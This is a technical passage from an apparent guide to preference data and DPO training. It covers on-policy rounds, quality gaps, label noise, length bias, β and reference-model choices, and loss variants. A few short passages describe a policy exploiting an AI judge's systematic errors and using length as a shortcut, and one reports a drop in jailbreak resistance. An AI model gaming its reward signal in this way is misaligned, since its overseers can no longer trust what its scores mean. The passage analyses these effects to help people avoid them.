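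### Coverage that improves from round to round

On-policy training can also run in rounds, with the updated policy writing the next batch of responses. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a basic version of this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, an annotator labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. The loss always uses the original reference model, so every round has the same target policy, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and the target's divergence from that model does not grow with the number of rounds.

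Their definition of coverage compares how much the responses vary. A policy covers the target well if its responses vary in every feature in which the target's responses vary. The coverage constant is the largest factor by which the target's variance exceeds the policy's in any direction. With a single feature that a response either has or lacks, the calculation is short. If a share p of responses has the feature, its variance is p(1 − p), and the two responses in a pair differ in the feature with probability 2p(1 − p). Only pairs that differ can teach the model anything about it. Suppose that the target policy has the feature half the time:

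| Share of the policy's responses with the feature | Coverage constant | Informative pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 180 |
| 50% | 1 | 500 |

If the first round raises the share from 1% to 10%, the next 1,000 pairs contain 180 informative comparisons instead of 20. With a fixed dataset from the original model, the rate would stay at 20 per 1,000, however many pairs the builder collected.

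Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each batch is large enough, roughly proportional to the initial coverage constant C, the error shrinks by a constant factor every round, so reaching an error of ε takes a total number of comparisons proportional to C·log(1/ε). They also prove that any method restricted to samples from the initial policy needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000, though the theorem leaves out constants that could make the practical difference smaller.

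The benefit comes from coverage, and on-policy sampling is only one way to get it. If another model wrote the offline responses, that model's coverage of the target replaces C in the lower bound, so responses from a well-chosen outside model can be better than those from a weak starting policy. The researchers also design a sampler that selects informative comparisons before training begins. In their theory, the sampler needs only two rounds and does not depend on how well the initial policy covers the target.

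The proofs assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features (up to the normalising term), that the target also has this form, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. In experiments on language models, on-policy DPO outperformed the offline version and improved steadily from round to round. The researchers say existing methods may get worse with more rounds.

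### Risks of heavy on-policy use

Pan and colleagues limited on-policy responses to 20% because they expected heavier use to destabilise training and cause a large drop in performance. They cited two earlier papers for this, including the Tülu 3 report, but did not test larger shares. Kim and colleagues reported steady gains from training entirely on fresh responses, so the danger probably depends on how the rounds are run.

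Label quality is one likely factor. The convergence proof assumes that the annotator's errors are random and average out. A reward model or AI judge has systematic errors, and a policy that trains against the same judge in every round has more chances to exploit them. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training with one AI annotator can lead to overfitting or degenerate output.

Training repeatedly on its own output can also make a model's responses less varied. Ren and Sutherland expect the strengthening of already likely text to have more serious consequences in this setting. In the example with one feature, a policy that overshoots its target and shows the feature in 99% of its responses is back to 20 informative pairs per 1,000. Its two responses to a prompt are also more likely to be near-copies, and DPO on such pairs can lower the probability of both. It is therefore worth checking,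 before labelling a new batch, how often the two responses differ in ways that matter for the task. If they rarely do, adding responses from another source will probably teach the model more than another round of its own.

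## Response quality, size of the gap, label noise and length

Two pairs from the same source can differ a great deal in their quality gap, the difference between the scores of the chosen and the rejected response. The gap is easy to confuse with similarity, which concerns the wording of the two responses or the hidden states they produce in the model. A pair can have a large gap and very similar texts, or the reverse:

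| | Large quality gap | Small quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Similar texts | Two worked solutions that differ in one digit of the answer | Two refusals with slightly different wording |
| Dissimilar texts | A full explanation and an off-topic reply | Two equally good summaries in different words |

The size of the quality gap between two responses affects how reliable the label is, while their similarity affects whether DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. Filtering pairs on one measure doesn't fix problems with the other and may make them worse, because pairs with larger rating gaps in UltraFeedback tend to be closer in meaning.

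### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

A wider gap can come from a better chosen response, a worse rejected one or both, and most selection rules change both. Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3. They scored responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and built six datasets from UltraFeedback. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The SFT model scored 12.7%.

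| Dataset | Mean chosen score | Mean gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, better chosen responses | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Large gap, worse chosen responses | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Small gap, better chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Small gap, worse chosen responses | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |
| Chosen responses of the first row, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Chosen responses of the third row, wider gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |

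With the gap held nearly constant, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 points when it was small. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap raised the win rate by only 1.4 and 0.8 points in the two comparisons. Chosen quality still had the larger effect after adjusting for the size of the score changes: each extra point of chosen score raised the win rate by 4.0 and 2.3 points, compared with 0.9 and 0.3 points for each extra point of gap.

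The researchers also compare the first row with the third and the second with the fourth, and find larger effects of the gap: 4.6 and 3.0 points. These comparisons isolate the gap's effect less well because the chosen scores also differ, by 0.58 and 1.44.

In the equal-gap comparisons, raising the chosen score also raises the rejected score, so some of the benefit could come from better rejected responses. In another experiment, the researchers sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst and varied one side of the pair at a time. On UltraFeedback, with the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen one from "low" to "best" raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected one from "high" to "worst" raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%. On a smaller set of Open Assistant prompts, the gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points.

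Scores on other benchmarks changed less. GSM8K scores stayed between 78.6 and 80.8 in all the UltraFeedback runs of that experiment. On IFEval, which tests exact instructions such as word limits, every model trained on the Open Assistant pairs did worse than the SFT model. The largest drop, from 74.3 to 66.5, came from the pairs with the poorest chosen responses.

### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

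*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* presents evidence that a dataset doesn't need responses better than the model's own. According to the hypothesis, preference training can improve a model beyond the quality of the chosen responses, as long as they are better than the rejected ones in some useful way. This can happen even if SFT on the chosen responses would make the model worse.

The clearest test used a quality that a program can count, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections on average before training.

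| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with three sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three sections on both sides | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards responses with three sections. DPO on pairs that differed by a single section made it turn nearly every word into a heading. The labels favoured more sections without indicating how many were enough, and the model went far past anything in the data. This is useful if the pairs differ in real quality, but harmful if they differ only in a habit of style.

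For general quality, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The differences are small, but all are in the direction predicted by the hypothesis.

The effect was much larger in the full recipe described earlier, which used pairs from two small models. Training again started from the Tülu 3 SFT model, which averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks.

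| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the original data at 4.44 out of 5 and those from the 3B Qwen model at 3.98, yet training on either dataset gave almost the same result. Differences in similarity probably don't explain this, because the average embedding similarity within pairs was nearly equal in the two datasets, at 0.117 and 0.115. On GSM8K, training on the Llama pairs raised the score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the model that wrote the chosen responses scores 75.7.

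A proof for a much simpler model gives some idea of why this works. The model being trained, or student, is a linear classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its weight vector and the true one. Two other classifiers label random inputs, and training makes the better one's labels more likely and the worse one's less likely. The average update points along the difference between those two classifiers' vectors, each scaled to length 1. Because the better classifier's vector is at a smaller angle to the true one, this difference always points partly towards the true vector, even if the student is better than both classifiers.

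The rest of the difference is error. In a high-dimensional space, this error is usually almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so a short step does more good than harm. For a student with 80% accuracy, the researchers calculate that at least 90% of classifier pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

Training for too long still does damage. Let the true vector be (1, 0, 0, 0), the student (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), the better classifier (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and the worse one (0.3, 0, 0, 0.95). The student starts with a cosine similarity of 0.800 to the truth. Adding a tenth of the difference between the classifiers raises it to 0.805, adding a fifth lowers it to 0.798, and adding half lowers it to 0.740. Each equal step adds the same useful amount, but the errors accumulate, so quality rises and then falls as the student moves away from its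 starting point, as it does in real DPO runs.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Two groups trained the same SFT model with DPO. Most of their results are compatible, but one group concluded that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, while the other stressed the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses.

The delta-learning researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Average performance rose with the quality gap between paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's scale of 1 to 5, and then levelled off. Pan and colleagues found that widening the gap did little, which would make sense if even the smallest gaps in their experiments were already past that point. We can't check this directly because the two scoring scales have no common unit.

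Both studies also found that poor chosen responses limit the gain. Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the SFT model, helped less than expected from the size of the gap.

The two studies disagree about how much it helps for chosen responses to be better than the model's own. In the Qwen experiments, going beyond the SFT model's level brought little further benefit, whereas the other study found gains up to its best tier. The choice of benchmark probably explains part of this difference. In the Qwen experiments too, the AlpacaEval score rose more than any other, from 12.2 to 36.1 with the 3B over 1.5B pairs, but averaging over 11 tests dilutes an improvement in one.

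The GSM8K result above also counts against treating the quality of the chosen responses as a general ceiling, as Pan and colleagues do.

I read the two studies as suggesting that someone building a dataset should first make sure the gap isn't tiny, then improve the chosen responses at least until they match what the model already writes.

DPO can make a model worse even when the preferred responses are better on average than the rejected ones. This happened when responses from the 72B Qwen model were paired with those from the 14B or 32B model, and both responses in the pair became less likely. The researchers suspect that this drop in likelihood is particularly harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

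The gap can also have the wrong sign for one skill. Qwen 3B is better than Qwen 1.5B on average but easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). It scores 57.6 on three tests of jailbreak resistance, compared with 71.1 for the smaller model. Training on pairs with the 3B model's responses as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected lowered the SFT model's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The reversed gap can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pairs, where the chosen responses came from the more resistant model. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible.

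### How bad the rejected response should be

Xiao and colleagues varied both the chosen and the rejected response in finer steps. They trained four starting models on each of their 21 datasets built from 200 samples per prompt, which gave 84 trained models. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response at the top of the distribution, or two standard deviations above the mean, with a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean.

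They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 23.8%.

| Rejected response | Best of 400 chosen | Two standard deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
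| At the mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% | – |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The win rates for the three middle positions in the first column are too close to tell apart. The drops at either end are much larger, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the extremes than for choosing exactly two standard deviations.

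The low scores at the bottom of the table fit the other studies, in which a small gap gave the model little to learn from. When the best response was paired with one scoring two standard deviations above the mean, the training loss hardly fell. The low scores in the top row are more surprising, and they explain why the usual rule of pairing the best response with the worst stops working when there are many samples. With 5, 20, 60 and 400 samples, that rule gave win rates of 45.2%, 46.9%, 43.0% and 42.0%, even though the training loss fell further with more samples.

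Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They argue theoretically that the gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of samples, so the log-sigmoid in the loss saturates and the pair contributes little. But their calculation uses the reward model's scores in the loss, whereas the DPO loss uses implicit rewards. A large score gap weakens the signal only after the policy has learned to order the pair with a large margin.

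Another possible reason is that a pair with a very bad response contains no information about the choice between good and ordinary ones. The formula for the optimal policy makes this visible at β = 1, if we assume independent draws:

| Distribution | Good | Ordinary | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Chosen responses | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rejected responses, mostly ordinary | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
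| Optimal policy for these | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Rejected responses, mostly broken | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Optimal policy for these | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0 |

When the rejected responses contain broken text, the policy mostly learns to avoid broken text, which it rarely generated anyway. At β = 0.1, both optimal policies would almost always generate the good response, so the difference would be in how quickly training reaches that point.

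The worst responses may also have a different kind of fault from the rest, such as endless repetition. If scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 200 would be on average 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, not far from the position that worked best. Yet with 200 samples, moving the rejected response from that position to the minimum lowered the win rate from 48.1% to 43.1%. A different kind of fault would explain why the win rate fell so suddenly, though this is a guess.

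The practical gain over the ordinary five-sample rule is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues measured 45.2% for that rule and 49.1% for their own method, a gain of 3.9 points. But they also quote 48.2% for the ordinary rule from an earlier paper with the same starting model, which would reduce the gain to 0.9 points.

### Large margins and the speed of training

Large gaps might still be useful for speeding up training. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) claims that DPO converges faster on pairs with a large difference in true reward and a large margin under the current policy, especially when the two agree.

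Let γ be the share of all possible pairs that meet both conditions. The theory gives an upper bound on the smallest squared gradient norm reached after a given number of training steps. If every pair is equally likely in training, one term of this bound is proportional to 1 + γc, where c is a constant between −1 and 0. If these large-margin pairs occur μ times as often, the factor becomes 1 + μγc. With γ = 0.3 and c = −0.8, doubling their frequency lowers the factor from 0.76 to 0.52.

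The theorem as printed restricts μ to values between 0 and 1, which make these pairs rarer and raise the limit. At μ = 0.5, for example, the factor is 0.88. The claim follows only for μ above 1, so the printed range is probably a mistake.

Even with that correction, the result is weak guidance for choosing data. It compares two upper bounds, which need not be close to what happens in either run, and it assumes that each response has its own parameter. It also measures progress by the size of the gradient, but a pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin has a small gradient because its weight is small, whether or not the policy is good. The condition on margins uses absolute values, so it also admits pairs that the policy orders incorrectly.

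The loss curves of Xiao and colleagues are consistent with the claim about speed. Wider gaps led to lower training losses. The pairs of best and worst responses had the lowest losses but did not produce the best model.

### What a wrong label does to the gradient

A pair with its labels swapped trains the policy to prefer the worse response, and its weight in the gradient, σ(−margin), rises as the policy learns the true ordering. At the first step, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.50. If the policy then learns the true ordering with a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12. A similar pair with swapped labels has a recorded margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as much. If 10% of the labels are wrong, those pairs account for 45% of the total weight. Their share grows as the policy learns the true ordering more strongly, so more of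 the gradient pushes against that ordering.

When similar pairs share one margin, correct labels push it up and wrong labels push it down. These effects balance at a finite margin, which is 2.20 with 10% wrong labels and 0.85 with 30%. Genuine disagreement among annotators at the same rates would produce the same margins. Random errors therefore limit how far the policy moves along a direction that many pairs share.

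However, a large network doesn't have to treat similar pairs alike, and over several epochs it can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. At β = 0.1, raising the margin of a pair with swapped labels from −2 to 2 changes the difference between its log-ratios by 40 nats. None of this change improves the model, and some of it will carry over to other text.

Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones because they don't cancel out. If a judge consistently prefers confident answers, every mistake this causes pushes the policy toward confident answers, and the loss rewards confidence as if it were part of answer quality.

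### Measured effects of noisy labels

The small Qwen pairs offer a test of label noise because they were labelled in two ways. A simple rule marked the 3B model's response as better than the 1.5B model's, and GPT-4o then relabelled the pairs. The two sets of labels matched in 80.5% of cases. DPO gave an average of 63.4 with the rule's labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's, so changing about one label in five hardly affected the average. Individual benchmarks moved more. With GPT-4o's labels, TruthfulQA rose from 57.7 to 62.4, and MATH, a test of competition problems, fell from 42.6 to 40.6. We don't know which set of labels was more accurate, so the comparison is more direct evidence that DPO tolerates disagreement between labels than that it tolerates wrong ones.

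Many pairs in HelpSteer2 have almost no gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and DPO on it produced small gains at best in Djuhera and colleagues' comparison of open datasets. It raised the average over 14 benchmarks by 0.4 points for a Llama model and 0.5 for a Qwen model, while UltraFeedback raised the same averages by 1.3 and 1.8 points. HelpSteer2's smaller size may account for much of this difference. Training on HelpSteer2 slightly lowered the average for SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 34.0 to 33.7.

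The most direct evidence comes from the HelpSteer3 test described earlier, where removing the pairs that a reward model would have labelled the other way added 0.7 and 0.4 points. Moderate noise therefore seems to lower broad averages by roughly half a point. But none of these experiments raises the share of wrong labels step by step with everything else fixed, so they don't show at what level noise becomes serious. They also provide little evidence about systematic errors, which a second judge with the same bias would miss. Some losses give less weight to suspicious pairs, and the next section discusses the choice of loss.

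### Length as a shortcut

Length is the most familiar systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response is longer in most pairs, the updates that favour length mostly point the same way and add up from the first steps. Updates that favour better answers partly cancel, because the reasons one answer is better than another vary from pair to pair.

A change in length also needs little divergence. Suppose the lengths of a model's responses are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. Making the responses 40 tokens longer on average requires a KL divergence of at least 40²/(2 × 60²) = 0.22 nats, far less than the 5.89 nats needed to raise the share of correct responses from 0.1% to 90%.

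Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study of overoptimisation found that the policy learns a systematic length difference early in training, and that small models and runs with small KL budgets rely on it most. A small model may be unable to represent subtler differences in quality, and a small KL budget leaves little room to learn them. A larger β may therefore fail to correct length bias, because it may first rule out the improvements that need more divergence and leave the extra length.

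The relabelled Qwen pairs isolate the effect of biased labels, since only the labels changed. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2 than the model trained on the size rule. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* attributes this to judge models' known preference for long responses. AlpacaEval's length correction then lowered the score of the model with the longer answers. Such a correction makes the evaluation fairer but does not change what the model has learned.

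Length also affects the margin directly, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If training lowers the log-probability of every token in a pair by 0.05 nats, a chosen response of 200 tokens loses 10 nats and a rejected response of 400 tokens loses 20. At β = 0.1 the margin grows by 1, even though the policy has become no better at distinguishing good text from bad.

Pairs in which the rejected response is longer than the chosen one are not rare. In the Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B data, the rejected responses averaged 1,318 tokens and the chosen ones 777. The researchers suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the token limit. A few such responses can raise the mean a lot, so it is safer to look at the median as well.

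### Statistics to compute before training

All of the following need only the dataset, the starting model and a scoring model. They are most informative when computed separately for each source of responses and each type of task.

- The scores of the chosen responses next to those of the starting model's own samples for the same prompts. If the chosen responses score much lower, improve them before widening the gap.
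- The distribution of the quality gap, in standard deviations of the model's own scores for each prompt. Look for a cluster near zero and for rejected responses from the extreme low end.
- The gap on each skill that matters, including safety. The source of the chosen responses may be the weaker one there.
- The share of pairs in which a second, independent scorer prefers the rejected response. Read a sample of these pairs to see which labels are wrong.
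- The share of pairs with a longer chosen response, and the mean and median difference in tokens.
- The accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only length and formatting, measured on pairs that it wasn't trained on. The further it is above 50%, the more a policy can lower its loss through style alone.
- The similarity of the two responses, preferably the length-normalised CHES score, tabulated against the quality gap.
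- The log-probability per token of both responses under the reference model, compared with that of its own samples.
- The number of duplicate prompts, of identical pairs with opposite labels and of responses that stop at the token limit.

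## Setting β, the reference model and the loss

Once the dataset is final, the remaining choices are β, the reference model and the loss. They affect how fast the policy moves, which responses gain probability and how much of the movement is useful, but they cannot correct a wrong label or supply a good response that the data lacks.

### The value of β

Most DPO runs use a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The open models Zephyr and Tülu 2 were both trained with 0.1. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested lower values, starting from the same SFT models. They trained on UltraFeedback for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

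| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | Degenerate text |

Both models did best with β well below 0.1, and both got worse when β was slightly smaller than its best value. Tülu scored below the SFT model it started from at β = 0.01, and it no longer wrote usable text at 0.005. The standard error of each win rate is about one point, so most neighbouring values are hard to tell apart, but the sharp drop at the smallest values is not noise. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss may have made small values look worse than they are, because that checkpoint often comes after quality has peaked.

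A small β also made the answers longer. At β = 0.01, the Mistral model's answers were 75% longer on average than before DPO. The marker that ends a response lost more probability than any other common token, and it lost more at smaller β. Liu and colleagues note that the KL constraint applies to whole responses and doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

The effect of β depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. A simple model shows how. Let h again be the margin divided by β, and suppose that h grows in proportion to the pair's weight, σ(−βh), starting at 0.05 nats per step. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, so the starting speed is roughly the same for any β. After t steps, h then satisfies

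h + (e^(βh) − 1)/β = 0.1t.

| β | h after 1,000 steps | After 2,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 29 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 79 | 107 |

In this model, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. At β = 0.1, training for three epochs instead of one increases h by half. At β = 0.01, it more than doubles h, because the weight has hardly begun to fall. When β is small, the drift therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and the length of the run, so lowering β may require a shorter run. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained for one epoch and chose between peak learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ and between β values of 0.01 and 0.1.

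A sensible search starts β at 0.1 and halves it until the win rate stops improving, evaluating several checkpoints from each run. Raising β slows both good and bad changes to the policy relative to the reference model. This helps when the policy is changing too fast, but it is a poor fix for preference pairs that train the policy toward the wrong behaviour.

### Starting with SFT on the chosen responses

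If other models wrote the dataset, people commonly run another round of SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues did this with Pythia models before preference training in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024).

This step makes the chosen responses more probable under the reference model, so the data represents the policy's own output better. It raises the probability of the rejected responses less, so they may stay improbable and cause squeezing. Ren and Sutherland found that more SFT made the later fall in likelihood steeper, which is a reason to keep this step short.

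### A stronger reference model

The reference model doesn't have to be the starting point. Liu and colleagues kept the same two starting models and replaced the reference with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scores 20.6% on AlpacaEval 2, or with Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.4%. These are the best results over all values of β:

| Starting model | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
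|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

A stronger reference model helped only when it came from the same family as the model being trained (Tülu 2 is built on Llama 2). With the Mistral reference, the Tülu model degenerated at every β of 0.1 or below. Where a stronger reference helped, the best β was 1, much larger than usual. This makes sense because a model loses less by staying close to a better reference.

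The practical case for this is weak. The best Mistral result only matched the reference model's score, so one could have started from that model instead. Tülu's gain of 0.7 points is within the noise. When the starting model differs from the reference model, the margins also don't start at zero, so checking that the loss begins at 0.693 no longer works.

### A reference model that follows the policy

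Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference during training, a method they call TR-DPO (the letters stand for "trust region"). A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update changes the reference's parameters after every step to

θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref,

where θ holds the policy's parameters.

The DPO loss gets flatter as margins grow. If training has begun to lower the probability of the chosen responses, a flat loss may make that hard to reverse. TR-DPO moves the reference model, which brings the margins back towards zero and restores the curvature. In a small artificial problem, plain DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO made those sequences less likely and the chosen ones more likely.

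TR-DPO allows more divergence from the starting model. If every round between hard updates reached its optimum and the rewards stayed the same, the policy after n rounds would be proportional to π_ref · exp(nr/β), where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum for a β that is n times smaller. Soft updates allow even more divergence. With α = 0.6, one of the better settings in the paper, the reference is never more than about two steps behind the policy, so margins stay near zero and every pair keeps a weight near one half. Only the learning rate and the number of steps then limit the drift.

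Even so, TR-DPO improved the win rate on Reddit summaries by 8.4% over DPO with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. On dialogue data, GPT-4 also rated the quality of TR-DPO models higher than that of DPO models at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. In Yuan and colleagues' later comparison, TR-DPO beat DPO by 1.4 to 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, depending on the starting model.

TR-DPO is worth trying when DPO stalls early or shifts probability away from good responses, but it is the wrong choice when the aim is to keep the model close to where it started. Measuring drift from the original model requires keeping a separate frozen copy of it, because the logged log-ratios are computed against a reference that changes during training.

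### No reference model

Removing π_ref from the DPO loss is the same as using a reference that gives every possible response equal probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the KL penalty then becomes a reward for entropy. When they tested this loss on Mistral, the best win rate was 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO, and the answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. The loss also needed a β of 100.

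SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also has no reference model but divides each log-probability by the length of the response:

L_SimPO = −E[log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )],

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a fixed target by which the chosen response should lead. Typical values of β are 2 to 10. These look large, but on a response of 200 tokens they correspond to 0.01 to 0.05 for a sum over tokens.

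Because SimPO divides by length, lowering the log-probability of every token in a pair by the same amount doesn't change its margin, whereas it increases the DPO margin if the rejected response is longer. Dividing by length doesn't remove a systematic preference for long answers from the labels, and the SimPO loss has no term that refers to the starting model. SimPO saves the memory and computation of a second model, although measuring the divergence still requires one.

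### Pairs on which the reference prefers the rejected response

Yuan and colleagues identify a problem with the fixed reference that concerns a large share of ordinary data. Define

Δ = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)

for the policy and Δ_ref in the same way for the reference, so that the DPO margin is β(Δ − Δ_ref). When Δ_ref is negative, the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. The DPO gradient then fades as soon as the policy does better than the reference, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response. The researchers call this premature satisfaction.

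If β = 0.1 and Δ_ref = −30, the pair's weight starts at 0.50. Once training has raised Δ to −10, the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.12, but the rejected response is still e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the chosen one.

Their correction, Hybrid-DPO, treats the reference as neutral on such pairs:

L = −E[log σ( β(Δ − max(0, Δ_ref)) )].

On all other pairs it is identical to DPO. In the example, the weights change as follows:

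| Δ under the policy | Weight in DPO | Weight in Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −30 (start) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −10 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| +20 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The problem is common. On UltraFeedback, a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO still preferred the rejected response in about 45% of pairs, and less-trained versions did so more often. A better reference therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

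In a comparison with identical settings, Hybrid-DPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. The full recipe in the paper does better still, but it also uses a SimPO-trained reference and subtracts a constant of 10 from Δ. These are its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | Full Hybrid-DPO recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
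| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

For the Llama models, the full recipe beat DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the change to the loss accounts for about half the gain.

The correction could encourage longer answers. A response can have a low probability just because it is long. If every token has a probability of one half, a chosen response of 300 tokens has a log-probability 139 nats lower than a rejected one of 100, whatever their quality. The correction gives such pairs extra weight. The results for Mistral Instruct are consistent with this concern, since the raw win rate rose by 16.5 points over DPO and the length-controlled one by only 3.8. The correction also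 requires a larger change in the log-ratios, so divergence is likely to rise. And if the label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, Hybrid-DPO gives the wrong label more weight, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Losses that hold up the chosen response

The simplest remedy for likelihood displacement is to add an SFT term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − α · E[log π(y_w|x)].

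The balance between the DPO and SFT terms changes during training. At β = 0.1, DPO's upward push on the chosen response has a coefficient of 0.05 at the start and 0.012 once the margin reaches 2. An SFT term with α = 0.05 therefore supplies half of the total upward push at first and four fifths of it later. As training continues, it increasingly resembles plain imitation of the chosen responses.

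That may explain the mixed results. The SFT term prevented the collapse in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, but it reduced win rates on chat data. Nguyen and colleagues measured 66.5% with the term and 71.1% without it on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. The term is most useful where few responses are acceptable, as with refusals or exact solutions.

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference:

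L = −E[log σ( margin − βλ · max(0, log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)]) )].

In the earlier pair, the chosen response lost 10 nats and the rejected one lost 30. At β = 0.1, the margin is 2 and the DPO loss is 0.127. With λ = 5, the penalty is 5, so the argument of σ becomes −3 and the loss is 3.05. If the chosen response had gained 5 nats and the rejected one had lost 15, the loss would still be 0.127.

While the penalty is active, it multiplies the upward push on the chosen response by 1 + λ. In the gradient entanglement notation, the chosen response then loses probability only if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ exceeds (1 + λ)‖g_w‖², so at λ = 5 the threshold is six times as high as without the penalty. The penalty doesn't control any other response, and it can block the kind of fall in chosen likelihood that accompanied improvement in the summarisation runs.

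### Learning from scores

Reward-model distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the labels with the scores of a reward model. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

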